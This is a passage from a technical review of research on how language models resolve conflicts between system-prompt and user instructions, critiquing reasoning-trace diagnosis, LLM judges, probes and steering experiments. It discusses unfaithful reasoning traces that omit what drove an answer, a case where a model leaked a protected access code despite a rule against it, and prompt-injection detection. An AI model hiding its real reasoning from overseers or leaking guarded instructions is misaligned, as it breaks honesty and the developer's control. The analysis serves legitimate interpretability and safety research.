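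However, the appendix rule makes the results for long conversations less specific. Kariyappa and Suh interpret the growing share of identification failures as difficulty in recovering the system prompt's instruction. But under the appendix rule, some of these failures may be traces in which the model mentions both instructions and misses only the conflict between them. Both kinds are detection failures, but a reminder of the system prompt's instruction might fix only the first. Publishing the judge's four answers separately would show how many failures are of each kind.

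Even those answers wouldn't identify every cause of a resolution failure, because none of the four questions covers which role the model attributed each instruction to. A model that attributes the developer's rule to the user therefore gets the same label as one that identifies the source correctly but ranks it wrongly.

### Right decision, wrong response

In Kariyappa and Suh's example of a realization failure, the user asked only for a pseudocode translation of the system prompt. The model noted in its trace that it must not reveal the access code, "noragrets", but then included it in the pseudocode.

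The model needed to leave one word out of an otherwise complete translation, and stating the rule beforehand wasn't enough. This is a different problem from a user persuading a model to give up a secret. Kariyappa and Suh also describe refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that quote the phrase the model was supposed to protect. An invented example is "I can't reveal the code noragrets." A model that writes this already gives the system prompt priority, so more training on the order of priority probably wouldn't help.

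Claude's results are hard to reconcile with its answers to direct questions, though, because its input check missed about a fifth of the safety conflicts. We would expect at least some of its failures to come from those conversations and to be detection failures. Claude may have complied in most of those conversations anyway, or noticed conflicts during the task that it missed when asked. The judge may also have been too lenient in assessing its traces. Comparing the two results for each conversation would help decide between these explanations.

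Reasoning models also break output requirements when no instructions conflict. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 50 failures. Models that answered directly were more likely to reason incorrectly, while models that reasoned first often found the right solution and then broke an output requirement. So at least some realization failures are probably unrelated to the instruction hierarchy.

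The reasoning trace itself may contribute to these failures. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) divided responses into six groups by reasoning length and found that models followed instructions less well after longer reasoning. The proposed explanation is that a long trace puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, as the unrelated chat does in IHEval-Long. But harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, so the grouping alone can't establish that length is the cause. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a manual study of more than 1,500 examples, reasoning helped models satisfy their constraints in some cases and hurt in others.

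### What a trace can leave out

Everything so far assumes that the trace shows how the model reached its response. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on for its final answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the answer or because it includes reasoning that didn't.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem with two paths from the prompt to the answer:

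prompt → trace → answer

prompt → answer

On the first path, the prompt affects the answer only through what the model writes in its trace, while on the second it affects the answer directly. The second path is always possible in an instruction conflict because the user's message is still in the model's input when it writes the final response. The message can therefore shift the response toward four sentences even if the model has just planned ten.

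Omissions from a model's written reasoning mostly affect the count of missed conflicts. In one common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models frequently answered according to the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An instruction can also affect an answer without being mentioned. A model might detect the conflict between the developer's minimum and the user's limit, then follow the user without mentioning the minimum. This would be wrongly diagnosed as an identification failure.

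Kariyappa and Suh didn't diagnose the traces of successful responses, which are needed for comparison. Suppose Qwen doesn't mention the conflict in half of its failed traces. If it also leaves the conflict out of half of its successful ones, the omission is almost no evidence about why it failed. The omission is much more informative if Qwen nearly always mentions the conflict when it succeeds.

Researchers could instead tell the model to record every conflict in its trace, but models are bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. In *ReasonIF* (2025), six reasoning models followed instructions such as "use JSON" 15.6% of the time when they applied to the trace and 57.3% of the time when they applied to the main response. Zheng and colleagues' hint did get Qwen3-8B to write more about the conflict, but it also raised compliance, so the traces don't show what the model would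 have noticed without the hint.

### Reasoning that comes after the choice

A model may also discuss a conflict after it has in effect chosen a side. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their reasoning. The two often didn't match, and in the most common mismatch the model kept reasoning after it had settled.

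Du and colleagues measured how much individual steps matter. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, had it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They then did the same from just after the next step. The difference is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is all the text before the step and a is the step. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability of reaching it from s followed by a.

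Their results on math problems show that the wording of a step can be misleading. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. A general remark about the problem setup left the probability unchanged, but a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The outcome was often largely settled when the reasoning began. In 61% of responses with reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every step of the trace. The trace mattered more for wrong answers, which are a closer parallel to hierarchy failures. Of the responses that ended in a wrong answer, the model was committed to that answer from the start in only 12.4%. However, these are small models solving math problems, and choosing between two instructions may need much less reasoning than a competition problem.

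The same method would work well on instruction conflicts, with researchers measuring how often the model complies with the system prompt instead of how often it reaches its original answer. They could find the sentence in which the model writes that the system prompt takes priority, then have the model continue many times from just before that sentence and many times from just after it. If compliance rises from 40% to 90%, the sentence has a large effect. If compliance stays at 40%, the model wrote the right rule but didn't act on it.

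Repeated sampling could also help explain realization failures. Suppose a trace ends with a plan for 10 sentences and the response has 4. If 49 of 50 new responses sampled from the same trace have at least 10 sentences, the original was a slip. If most have 4, the plan had little effect on the response, and it would be misleading to say that the model had decided correctly.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the text of a trace does influence a reasoning model's output, even though the model doesn't acknowledge it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the test used only one type of hint.

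A written statement that two instructions conflict is therefore better evidence than silence, because the statement becomes part of the input from which the model generates its response. If the model then follows the user, we know that this input pointed out the conflict, even if the model's stated reason for choosing the user is wrong. So trace diagnosis is more reliable when it finds a resolution failure, as it mostly did for Qwen on safety, than when it finds an identification failure.

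### How reliable is the judge?

Both conclusions also depend on a language model reading the traces correctly. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three language models as judges on 450 correct solutions to math problems, after replacing one step in each with an illogical one. The judges caught 83% to 95% of the errors when shown the altered step and what came before it. When shown the whole solution, they identified the exact step only 56% to 68% of the time. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none.

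The judges also overrated the completeness of solutions with missing steps. When Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave an average completeness score of about 3 out of 4. If a trace mentions both length limits, such a judge might assume that the model had noticed the conflict. The judge would then misclassify an identification failure as a resolution failure, or as a realization failure if it also assumed that the model had prioritized the right instruction.

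Kariyappa and Suh's judge has an easier task, since its prompt describes the conflict and what to look for. But that description could lead the judge to conclude that the model noticed the conflict when its trace merely lists the instructions. The judge is also told that the response failed, which might make it search the reasoning more closely for mistakes.

Using several judges can reduce errors peculiar to one of them. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi used three to label 6,750 turns of conversation with reasoning models. But all three may share a tendency to fill in missing steps. A better check would be to have people label a mixed sample of traces from successful and failed cases without seeing the responses. This would give an error rate for the judge and show how often models mention a conflict before handling it correctly.

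## Reading the conflict from a model's activations

A model can detect a conflict without mentioning it in its reasoning trace, and many models don't write a trace at all. Activations are a more complete record. Zeng and, separately, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely follows the system prompt in a conflict. Both sets of probes could predict which instruction the model would follow before it produced any output. Zeng concluded that the model detects conflicts but doesn't resolve them reliably. However, these predictions don't show that the model detects conflicts, because it could settle on one instruction without detecting that another conflicts with it.

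### How a linear probe works

At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents every token as a list of 4,096 activations. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted values and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The probe predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If a token had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −4, the score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 4 = 1. With three labels, the probe has a separate set of weights for each and predicts the label with the highest score.

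To fit the weights, researchers run the model on many prompts with known labels and record the activations at one layer. They then test the probe on other prompts. High accuracy means that the activations differ between the labels in a way that a weighted sum can pick out. It doesn't mean that later layers use this difference, or that it is the one the researchers had in mind. For example, a probe trained to tell angry emails from friendly ones might only detect exclamation marks.

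### Predicting the winner

Zeng expanded the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, except those over capitalization, into 120,000 prompts. Each conflict appears in four framings. One sets the system prompt against the user, and the others are the three social framings from *Control Illusion*, such as a CEO against an intern.

Zeng labeled each prompt by whether the model's response followed the primary instruction (from the system prompt or the higher-status source), the secondary instruction, or neither. The probes had to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins.

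The probes reached an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.89 in every setting. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose steeply through the early layers and leveled off around layer 10 of 32. Zeng infers that the model represents its decision early on.

The probe could also be predicting the winner from what the instructions ask for. By layer 10 the activations probably represent this content too, and models often strongly favor one option regardless of who asks for it. If Llama-3.1-8B nearly always writes a long post when the two instructions disagree about length, a probe can predict the winner from which side asked for a long post, whether or not the model has resolved the conflict yet.

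Zeng also compared the directions of the probes' weights in activation space using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions for the three social framings were similar to one another, but the direction for the system-user conflict was nearly perpendicular to all of them. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict differently.

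That evidence is weaker than it looks, because probes for the same thing can also point in different directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted probes to the same labels with three methods, and the average cosine similarities between the resulting directions, ignoring sign, were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Zeng used one method throughout, so the resemblance among the social framings still needs an explanation. The probes may have grouped the prompts by layout, since the social framings all put both instructions in one message, while the system/user framing splits them across two.

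### An average that rewards guessing

An AUC can be calculated in more than one way when there are three possible outcomes. Zeng used the micro-average, which pools the scores for all the outcomes. Each prompt contributes three scores, one for the outcome that occurred and two for the outcomes that didn't. The micro-averaged AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen score for an outcome that occurred is higher than a randomly chosen score for one that didn't.

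This rewards a probe for knowing which outcomes are common. Suppose the model follows the user in 80% of conflicts, neither side in 14% and the system prompt in 6%, which is close to the 6.8% that Geng and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B. A predictor that never looks at the prompt could give these three frequencies as its scores every time:

| Outcome | Fixed score | Share of correct outcomes | Share of incorrect outcomes |
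|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 0.80 | 80% | 10% |
| Follows neither | 0.14 | 14% | 43% |
| Follows the system prompt | 0.06 | 6% | 47% |

The last column follows from the first. "Follows the user" is incorrect for 20% of prompts, for example, and since each prompt has two incorrect outcomes, that makes 10% of the total. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUC is

0.80 × (0.43 + 0.47 + 0.05) + 0.14 × (0.47 + 0.215) + 0.06 × 0.235 ≈ 0.87

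If the outcomes split this way, a predictor that ignores the prompt gets an AUC of 0.87, so 0.89 is only a small improvement. Calculating the AUC separately for each outcome would reveal such a predictor, because it gives every prompt the same scores and would get exactly 0.5 each time.

The probes learned something from the activations, since their AUC rose across layers and a fixed guess would score the same at every layer. Without the class frequencies, it is hard to tell how much.

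The same problem affects Zeng's claim that the model encodes its decision earlier and more strongly in system/user conflicts than in social ones. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B, at baseline, followed the higher-status instruction in 42% to 48% of plainly worded social conflicts. These outcomes are much more even than those in system/user conflicts. With a split of 45%, 40% and 15%, a predictor that ignores the prompt would score only 0.65. Probes for system/user conflicts therefore start with a large advantage unrelated to how the model encodes its decision.

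### Tracing a word back to the instructions

The pushes that Zeng measured on the first token of each reply, described earlier, come from a method called logit attribution. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. This score is, roughly, a sum of contributions from the model's layers, and the part that comes from attention divides further into contributions from individual tokens in the prompt. An attention head is one of the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Through one head, an earlier token t adds the following amount to the logit of the chosen token y:

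contribution of t = α · (r · W v)

The attention weight α is how strongly the head attends to t, and v is the information it takes from t. The matrix W converts v into the form the rest of the model uses, and r is the direction that raises the logit of y. Adding up these contributions over all heads, layers and tokens in an instruction gives the instruction's total contribution to the logit of y, which is C₁ for the primary instruction and C₂ for the secondary one.

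Zeng and colleagues note that the method's derivation ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step between layers. The method also counts only direct contributions from attention, so if tokens in the user's message absorb information from the system prompt in an early layer and pass it on in a later one, it attributes that information to the user.

Zeng turns the two pushes into shares:

S₁ = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂) and S₂ = C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

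The shares add up to 1, but one can be negative. Opposite signs mean that the two pushes oppose each other, which Zeng counts as the model detecting the conflict.

| Framing | Primary share at least as large | Shares have opposite signs | Primary share positive, secondary negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52% | 25.61% | 10.92% |
| Majority against minority | 71.01% | 16.42% | 71.74% |

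The last column can't be a percentage of all prompts, although the caption describes every column that way. It covers prompts in which the primary share is positive and the secondary share negative, and these can't make up 71.74% of prompts if the signs differ in only 16.42%. The 10.92% for system against user is also impossible, because the primary share is larger than the secondary in all such prompts, and it was at least as large in only 6.52% of prompts.

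The numbers make sense if the last column is a percentage of the prompts with opposite signs. The primary instruction then has the positive share in 0.2561 × 0.1092 ≈ 2.8% of all system/user prompts and 0.1642 × 0.7174 ≈ 11.8% of all majority/minority prompts. On this reading, the instruction with majority support lost in 28% of the majority/minority prompts with opposite signs, so Zeng overstates the result by writing that it reliably wins them.

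### When a share has the wrong sign

The shares have a further problem, which appears when the total push is negative. Here are three invented cases:

| System's push C₁ | User's push C₂ | Total | System's share S₁ | User's share S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the system's instruction changes the chosen token's logit by +3 and the user's changes it by −1, the shares have the right signs. With +1 and −3, the total is negative, so dividing by it reverses both signs. The case would count as a win for the user, even though the user's instruction lowered the logit of the token the model chose. With −1 and −3, both instructions lowered the logit, and the user's gets the larger share because it lowered the logit more.

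The total can be negative because the rest of the prompt and the model's other components also contribute to the logit. They can make a token win even when both instructions lower its logit. When the pushes have opposite signs, the larger push in absolute value gets the positive share, whether it raises or lowers the logit.

This doesn't affect the figure of 25.61%, because dividing both pushes by the same number can't change whether their signs differ. It may affect the other two columns. Zeng and colleagues later describe this result by comparing the pushes themselves, checking whether C₁ is at least as large as C₂. That avoids the reversal, but it gives the same answer as comparing shares only when the total is positive.

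### Does an opposing push mean that the model noticed?

Zeng writes in the conference abstract that Llama-3.1-8B "notices these conflicts but lacks a stable rule to prefer the system". If so, the model's errors are resolution failures.

Opposing pushes are poor evidence that a model has detected a conflict. A network can add them together without detecting one, and they can also occur when the instructions are compatible. Suppose the system prompt asks for a post in French and the user asks for one that opens with the word "Tokyo". The user's instruction raises the logit of "Tokyo", and the instruction to write in French may well lower it, but the model can follow both. Zeng analyzed only prompts that contain a conflict, so we don't know how often compatible instructions push in opposite directions. If they also do so 25% of the time, the same rate as conflicting instructions, the measure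 doesn't distinguish between the two.

It also misses most conflicts. In about three quarters of the system/user prompts, both instructions pushed the first token the same way. For example, a post of 4 sentences and a post of 10 can both start with "Japan". The first token is informative in a conflict over language, where "Je" shows that the response is in French, but much less so in a conflict over length.

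The abstract gives a different figure for opposing pushes, 17%. It describes this as close to how often the model acknowledged the conflict in Geng and colleagues' experiment, which was 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The full paper's figure of 25.61% doesn't match that rate.

### A better probe and a harder baseline

Balp-Straffon and colleagues avoided the problem with unequal classes. They left out responses that didn't clearly follow one side and trained on equal numbers of responses that followed the system prompt and responses that followed the user. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each outcome, so a probe that always predicts the user gets 50%.

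On Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods were most accurate at different layers when applied to the last token of the prompt. The simplest uses the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, and it reached 81% accuracy at layer 14. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, reached 92% at layer 20. The best method adjusts the difference between averages for how the activations vary together, and it reached 97% at layer 26. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes weren't just memorizing noise.

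They also recognized that high accuracy isn't surprising, because a model that sometimes follows the system prompt and sometimes the user must differ internally between the two cases. So they tested how well a baseline classifier could predict which instruction the model would follow from a description of the prompt, without any activations. The classifier received four facts: which of the 41 conflicts the prompt contained, the style of the system prompt, the style of the user's message, and which of the two constraints was in the system prompt.

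| Model | Best probe | Prompt description only | Where the probe read the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 80% | Last token of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 75% | Last token of the response |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 77% | First token of the response |

The probes beat the baseline by 16 to 20 points. But the replication on Qwen2.5-7B is less impressive than the result on Llama-3.1-8B, because its probe reads activations at the last token of the response, after the model has written its answer. Those activations can reflect whether the text is in JSON or in Chinese, so the probe doesn't have to predict anything.

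### What the baseline couldn't learn

The baseline also had a handicap. It was a logistic classifier that gave each fact its own fixed weight, so it couldn't learn that a fact matters differently in different conflicts. Two of the benchmark's pairs show why this matters. Suppose that a model always writes in English and with normal capitalization, whoever asks for what:

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Model writes in | Winner |
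|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | Normal capitalization | Normal capitalization | User |
| Normal capitalization | All capitals | Normal capitalization | System |
| English | Spanish | English | System |
| Spanish | English | English | User |

The winner depends entirely on the prompt, but neither the conflict nor the placement of the constraints is enough to predict it alone. Each side wins once in each conflict, so knowing the conflict doesn't help. Knowing whether the system prompt has the first or second constraint of a pair doesn't help either. The benchmark lists all capitals and English first in their pairs, and the system prompt loses with one and wins with the other. A classifier that uses the combination of the two facts gets every case right, which is impossible for one that gives each fact a fixed weight.

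*Control Illusion* found that real models do have such preferences. A baseline with interactions (separate weights for combinations of facts) would therefore probably score above 80% on Llama-3.1-8B, which would narrow the 17-point gap. How much it would narrow is an open question, but one that would be easy to test. The 41 conflicts, two arrangements, five system styles and five user styles make 2,050 combinations, and the benchmark tests each with 50 tasks. Researchers could record the usual winner for each combination on some of the tasks and use it to predict the winners on the others.

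If the probe still did better than this lookup table, it would be using information other than the constraints and their wording. If it did no better, it could still be detecting the model's decision, but we couldn't distinguish that from detecting the contents of the prompt.

### Predictions before there is a conflict

Other results in the paper suggest that the probes rely at least partly on the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b at several positions in the conversation, including the last token of the system prompt. They report that accuracy stayed high when they trained and tested at the same position, apparently including the system prompt's last token.

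The model processes text from left to right, so at the end of the system prompt it hasn't seen the user's message and has no conflict to detect. A probe there can only predict the winner from properties of the system prompt, such as which constraint it contains and how forcefully it is worded. Because each constraint in the benchmark has one fixed opponent, three of the baseline's four facts can be inferred from the system prompt alone. Probes trained at this position didn't work at later positions, and probes trained later didn't work at this one (47% to 53%), so the probes at the end of the full prompt must rely on something else. The early probes still show how well one can predict the winner without any information about a conflict.

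The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of constraint. If the model had a general signal for "the system prompt wins", a probe trained on conflicts over formatting should also work on conflicts over tone. Probes trained on one kind of constraint and tested on another averaged 50% accuracy (chance) for Qwen2.5-7B and 56% for gpt-oss-20b.

Even probes trained and tested within a single category averaged only 68% and 65% accuracy, compared with 95% and 93% for probes trained on all categories. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop. Part of the full probes' accuracy may also come from distinguishing between kinds of conflict, which doesn't help when every example is of the same kind.

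### Who won, or whether there was a conflict

Zeng's probes share the limitation noted earlier for those of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, and it is the most important one. All of these probes learned to predict which side won using only prompts that contain a conflict, so their accuracy is not evidence that the model can tell whether a conflict is present.

A probe could succeed even on a model that misses conflicts. For example, a model might lose track of the system prompt's rule in 90% of conversations and do what the user asks, but keep track of the rule and obey it in the other 10%. All its failures would be detection failures. But its activations would differ depending on whether it had kept track of the rule, and this difference would perfectly predict which instruction it followed. A probe trained to predict this could be close to 100% accurate, and a researcher might conclude that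 the model had detected every conflict and resolved most of them wrongly.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues are more careful than Zeng here. They describe an internal signal of the conflict's outcome and conclude that such a signal can coexist with a preference for the user. Their conclusion is correct, but it leaves open whether Llama-3.1-8B misses conflicts or resolves them wrongly. Asking the model directly doesn't settle this either, because in ConInstruct it also reported conflicts in most requests that had none.

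A method named for conflict detection can instead detect violations of the system prompt. In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the activations of finished responses to flag those that break the system prompt's rule after a conflicting request. With the threshold set to catch 95% of these responses on Mistral-7B, the network raised false alarms on 2.67% of the others. If the model obeys the system prompt despite the conflict, the network's correct output is "no problem". Detecting violations is useful to a developer, but a low score doesn't mean that the instructions were compatible.

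### The missing comparison

A direct test would train a probe to separate conflicting prompts from compatible ones, whatever the model then wrote. The prompts need careful matching, or the probe will find a shortcut. If only the conflicting prompts contained a length limit from the user, for example, the probe could just look for the limit. Crossing two system prompts with two user messages avoids this:

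| | User: fewer than 5 sentences | User: at least 12 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **System: at least 10 sentences** | Conflict | Compatible |
| **System: fewer than 6 sentences** | Compatible | Conflict |

Each instruction appears once in a conflict and once in a compatible prompt, so no single instruction gives away the label.

This design also suits linear probes, because they can't do the comparison themselves. Let s be +1 if the system prompt asks for a long post and −1 if it asks for a short one, and let u be the same for the user. If the activations recorded only these two facts, each along its own direction, a probe's score would have the form

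score = a·s + b·u + c

The two conflicts score a − b + c and −a + b + c, which average c. The two compatible prompts score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which also average c. So no choice of a, b and c can put both conflicts above both compatible prompts. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations also contain something that depends on the combination of the two instructions. A larger classifier with its own layers could compute that combination even if the activations represent the two instructions only separately.

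A probe that detects conflicts over sentence counts might only be picking up an incidental mix of the inputs, since networks mix their inputs in many ways that serve no purpose. A probe trained on length conflicts should therefore be tested on conflicts over language or format. If it worked on those too, the model would have something like a general signal for conflict.

Researchers could then check for the signal in conflicts where the model followed the user. If it is as strong there as in conflicts where the model followed the system prompt, the model probably detected the conflicts but resolved them wrongly. If it is mostly missing, the model more likely failed to detect them.

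### Conflicts between a text and what the model knows

Researchers have run much of this comparison for conflicts over facts. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions it could answer from memory, along with a passage that either supported or contradicted its answer. One probe classified the passages as supporting or contradictory. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14.

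A separate probe used only the contradictory passages and predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. It kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict first and then decides which source to use. The two probes peak only two layers apart, which is weak evidence for that order, because accuracy could also peak later for a label that is harder to decode. But the experiment does separate detecting a conflict from resolving it, which the probes for instruction conflicts do not. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), a fuller companion paper, also finds the conflict signal in the middle layers.

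Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, found a similar sequence in Hulu-Med 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They added a sentence that contradicted the image. The AUC of a probe detecting whether the input contained such a conflict leveled off above 0.97 around layers 17 to 21. The AUC of a probe predicting whether the model would follow the text or the image peaked three to five layers later. Disabling a few attention heads made the second probe much less accurate but left the first intact, so the model seems to represent the two kinds of information at least partly separately.

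In both experiments, the probe may be detecting something other than the conflict. A contradictory passage may contain a name that doesn't fit the rest of the text, and a probe could respond to that mismatch. The medical experiment uses clean inputs for comparison, so its probe may respond partly to the presence of inserted text. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* sets a harder task, in which a linear probe must distinguish three types of conflict from one another and from no conflict.

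None of these conflicts is between two instructions, and detecting that a passage contradicts a stored fact may be quite different from detecting that a developer and a user have given incompatible instructions. The capital of France appears in many training documents, whereas the developer's sentence limit appears once, in the prompt.

One could also probe for each instruction separately. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for arithmetic rules that models, including Llama-3.1-8B, must infer from examples. When one example follows a different rule from the rest, separate probes measure how strongly the activations encode the correct rule and the rival one. For the post about Japan, one could train one probe for the developer's minimum and another for the user's limit. If the minimum couldn't be read from the activations whenever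 the model wrote four sentences, the model would probably have lost the instruction. If both instructions could be read, the model could still have failed to compare them.

### Conflicts between a system prompt and a user

The closest work on instructions is *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security tool designed to detect prompt injections without flagging harmless instructions. It uses a classifier trained to sort messages into three classes: those with an instruction that opposes the higher-ranking one, those with an instruction that agrees with it, and those with neither. The labels don't depend on how the model responds.

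The classifier takes as input the model's attention between each token in the user's message and each token in the system prompt, in every head of every layer. The better version of the classifier processes each pair of tokens before averaging over all pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made almost no errors on new applications of the kinds it was trained on. A text classifier trained on the same examples missed between none and 72% of the opposing instructions, depending on the field, which suggests that wording alone isn't enough to identify them.

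Jia and colleagues then tested the classifier on IHEval's conflicts over rules without retraining it. Using Llama-3.1-8B's attention, it missed 9% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 6% of the compatible cases. The model itself averaged only 11.3 points out of 100 across all of IHEval's conflicts. Unless the model does far better on these rules than on the other tasks, its attention must often differ between conflicting and compatible instructions even when it goes on to follow the user.

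This is better evidence for a resolution failure than the probes provide, but the classifier is a small neural network and could itself be inferring the conflict from attention patterns that the model never uses for that purpose. The pattern it relies on is also ambiguous. Jia and colleagues found that the tokens of opposing messages attend less to the system prompt than those of other messages do. A model that was overlooking the system prompt might show the same pattern, so the classifier could be detecting conflicts from a symptom of the model's failure to detect them. Splitting the IHEval results by whether Llama-3.1-8B then obeyed the system prompt would help, because overlooking the system prompt should make the pattern stronger in conflicts where the model followed the user instead.

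## Changing activations to test what drives the choice

A classifier can pick up a signal in a model's activations that the model never uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of medical triage in which hazards could be detected from a model's activations with an AUC of 0.98, yet four ways of intervening on the model failed to make use of that signal. To learn whether a signal affects the response, researchers have to change it and see what the model does.

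The usual method is steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is a direction the researchers choose, and α sets the strength of the change. If h is (3, 1), v is (0, 1) and α is 2, the new activations h′ are (3, 3). Later layers compute from h′ instead of h. A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

### A vector that shortened answers

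Llama-3.1-8B deferred more to majorities than to system prompts, so Zeng tried to transfer that deference to system prompts by adding a vector to the model's activations. The vector was the average layer-12 activation in majority/minority conflicts minus the average in system/user conflicts, both taken at the last token of the prompt. Adding it during a system/user conflict should make the model favor the system prompt.

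In the main test, the user asked for the capital of China in at least 30 words, while the system prompt required fewer than 5. With α at 2, the model wrote a long sentence about Beijing. Higher values of α shortened the response, but at 10 it was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." None of the five responses Zeng quotes meets the system prompt's limit.

Zeng then swapped the two instructions. A vector that favored the system prompt should now have lengthened the response, but the vector shortened it again. A random vector of the same size also shortened responses at high strengths in the original order, but left them at about one word after the swap.

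Conflicts over the word "like" gave a similar result. When the system prompt asked for at least 10 uses and the user asked for fewer than 2, the steered model used it 20 times. With the instructions swapped, it used the word 339 times, repeating "I's like a genius" in a loop.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. But any response that follows one of these instructions breaks the other, so it's hard to say that the model followed instructions more. A simpler description is that the vector pushed toward short answers in one conflict and toward "like" in the other. The vector may also reflect the difference in layout between the two kinds of prompt. The test used only a handful of prompts, too few to separate these possibilities.

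### Four conflicts, each in two arrangements

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a larger test on the same model. They chose four conflicts from their benchmark and tested each one twice, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt, for a total of eight arrangements. They collected 96 responses per arrangement, or 768 for each setting of the vector.

Their most effective vector averaged the directions of four probes at layer 12, one for each conflict. It raised compliance from 13.2% to 39.5% at a strength of 5 and to 53.0% at a strength of 7. At a strength of 10, repetition became severe.

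These rates exclude incoherent responses because they can be counted as compliant. One of the other vectors seemed to reach 27.6% compliance, but 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops. However, excluding incoherent responses can also inflate the rate. Suppose 13 of 100 responses follow the system prompt, and steering makes 75 of the other 87 incoherent without changing anything else. The rate among coherent responses would rise from 13% to 13/25, or 52%, even though the number of responses that follow the system prompt stayed the same.

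The real result can't be only that, because compliance became very high in some arrangements:

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | System compliance rate at strength 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | Numbered list | 97% |
| Numbered list | Bulleted list | Above 65% |
| "Greetings" as first word | "Hello" as first word | 67% |
| "Hello" as first word | "Greetings" as first word | Above 65% |
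| Plain English | JSON | 85% |
| JSON | Plain English | Stayed at the floor |
| Present tense | Past tense | 95% |
| Past tense | Present tense | Stayed at the floor |

Even with the two arrangements where steering didn't work counted as 0%, these rates average at least 59%, above the overall rate of 53.0%. The overall rate pools all coherent responses, so steering probably made more responses incoherent in the arrangements where it worked than in those two.

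### Priority or a preference for certain formats?

In the conflict over JSON, steering produced plain English when the system prompt asked for it, but didn't produce JSON when the system prompt asked for that. In the conflict over tense, steering moved the model away from the past tense but never toward it. A vector that only discouraged JSON and the past tense would have the same effects without representing which instruction has priority.

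The tense checker also inflates one of the successes. It looks mainly for past-tense verbs and counts a reply without them as present tense. When a user asked for ways to save money, the steered model replied, "You will not be able to cook meals from scratch", and continued similarly. The checker counted this future-tense reply as following the system prompt's instruction to use the present tense.

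Balp-Straffon and colleagues also applied the vector in the opposite direction, on a prompt where the user asked for only a single JSON object. They describe the result as following the user even more emphatically. The steered model wrote more elaborate JSON, but it broke the user's instruction by adding an introductory sentence. The steering seems to have pushed the model toward JSON more than toward obeying the user.

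The conflicts over lists and first words are better evidence for priority. The same vector produced bullets when the system prompt asked for bullets and numbers when it asked for numbers, so its effect can't be a fixed bias toward one format. But the system prompt also comes first, so the vector might favor the earlier instruction regardless of who gave it. Researchers could check by steering the model on prompts with both instructions in one user message. They could also add the vector when the user asks for JSON and the system prompt doesn't mention format. If the model stops writing JSON, the vector affects format even without a conflict between instructions.

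So far, Balp-Straffon and colleagues have tested the vector only on the four conflicts they built it from.

### Why the best separator steered badly

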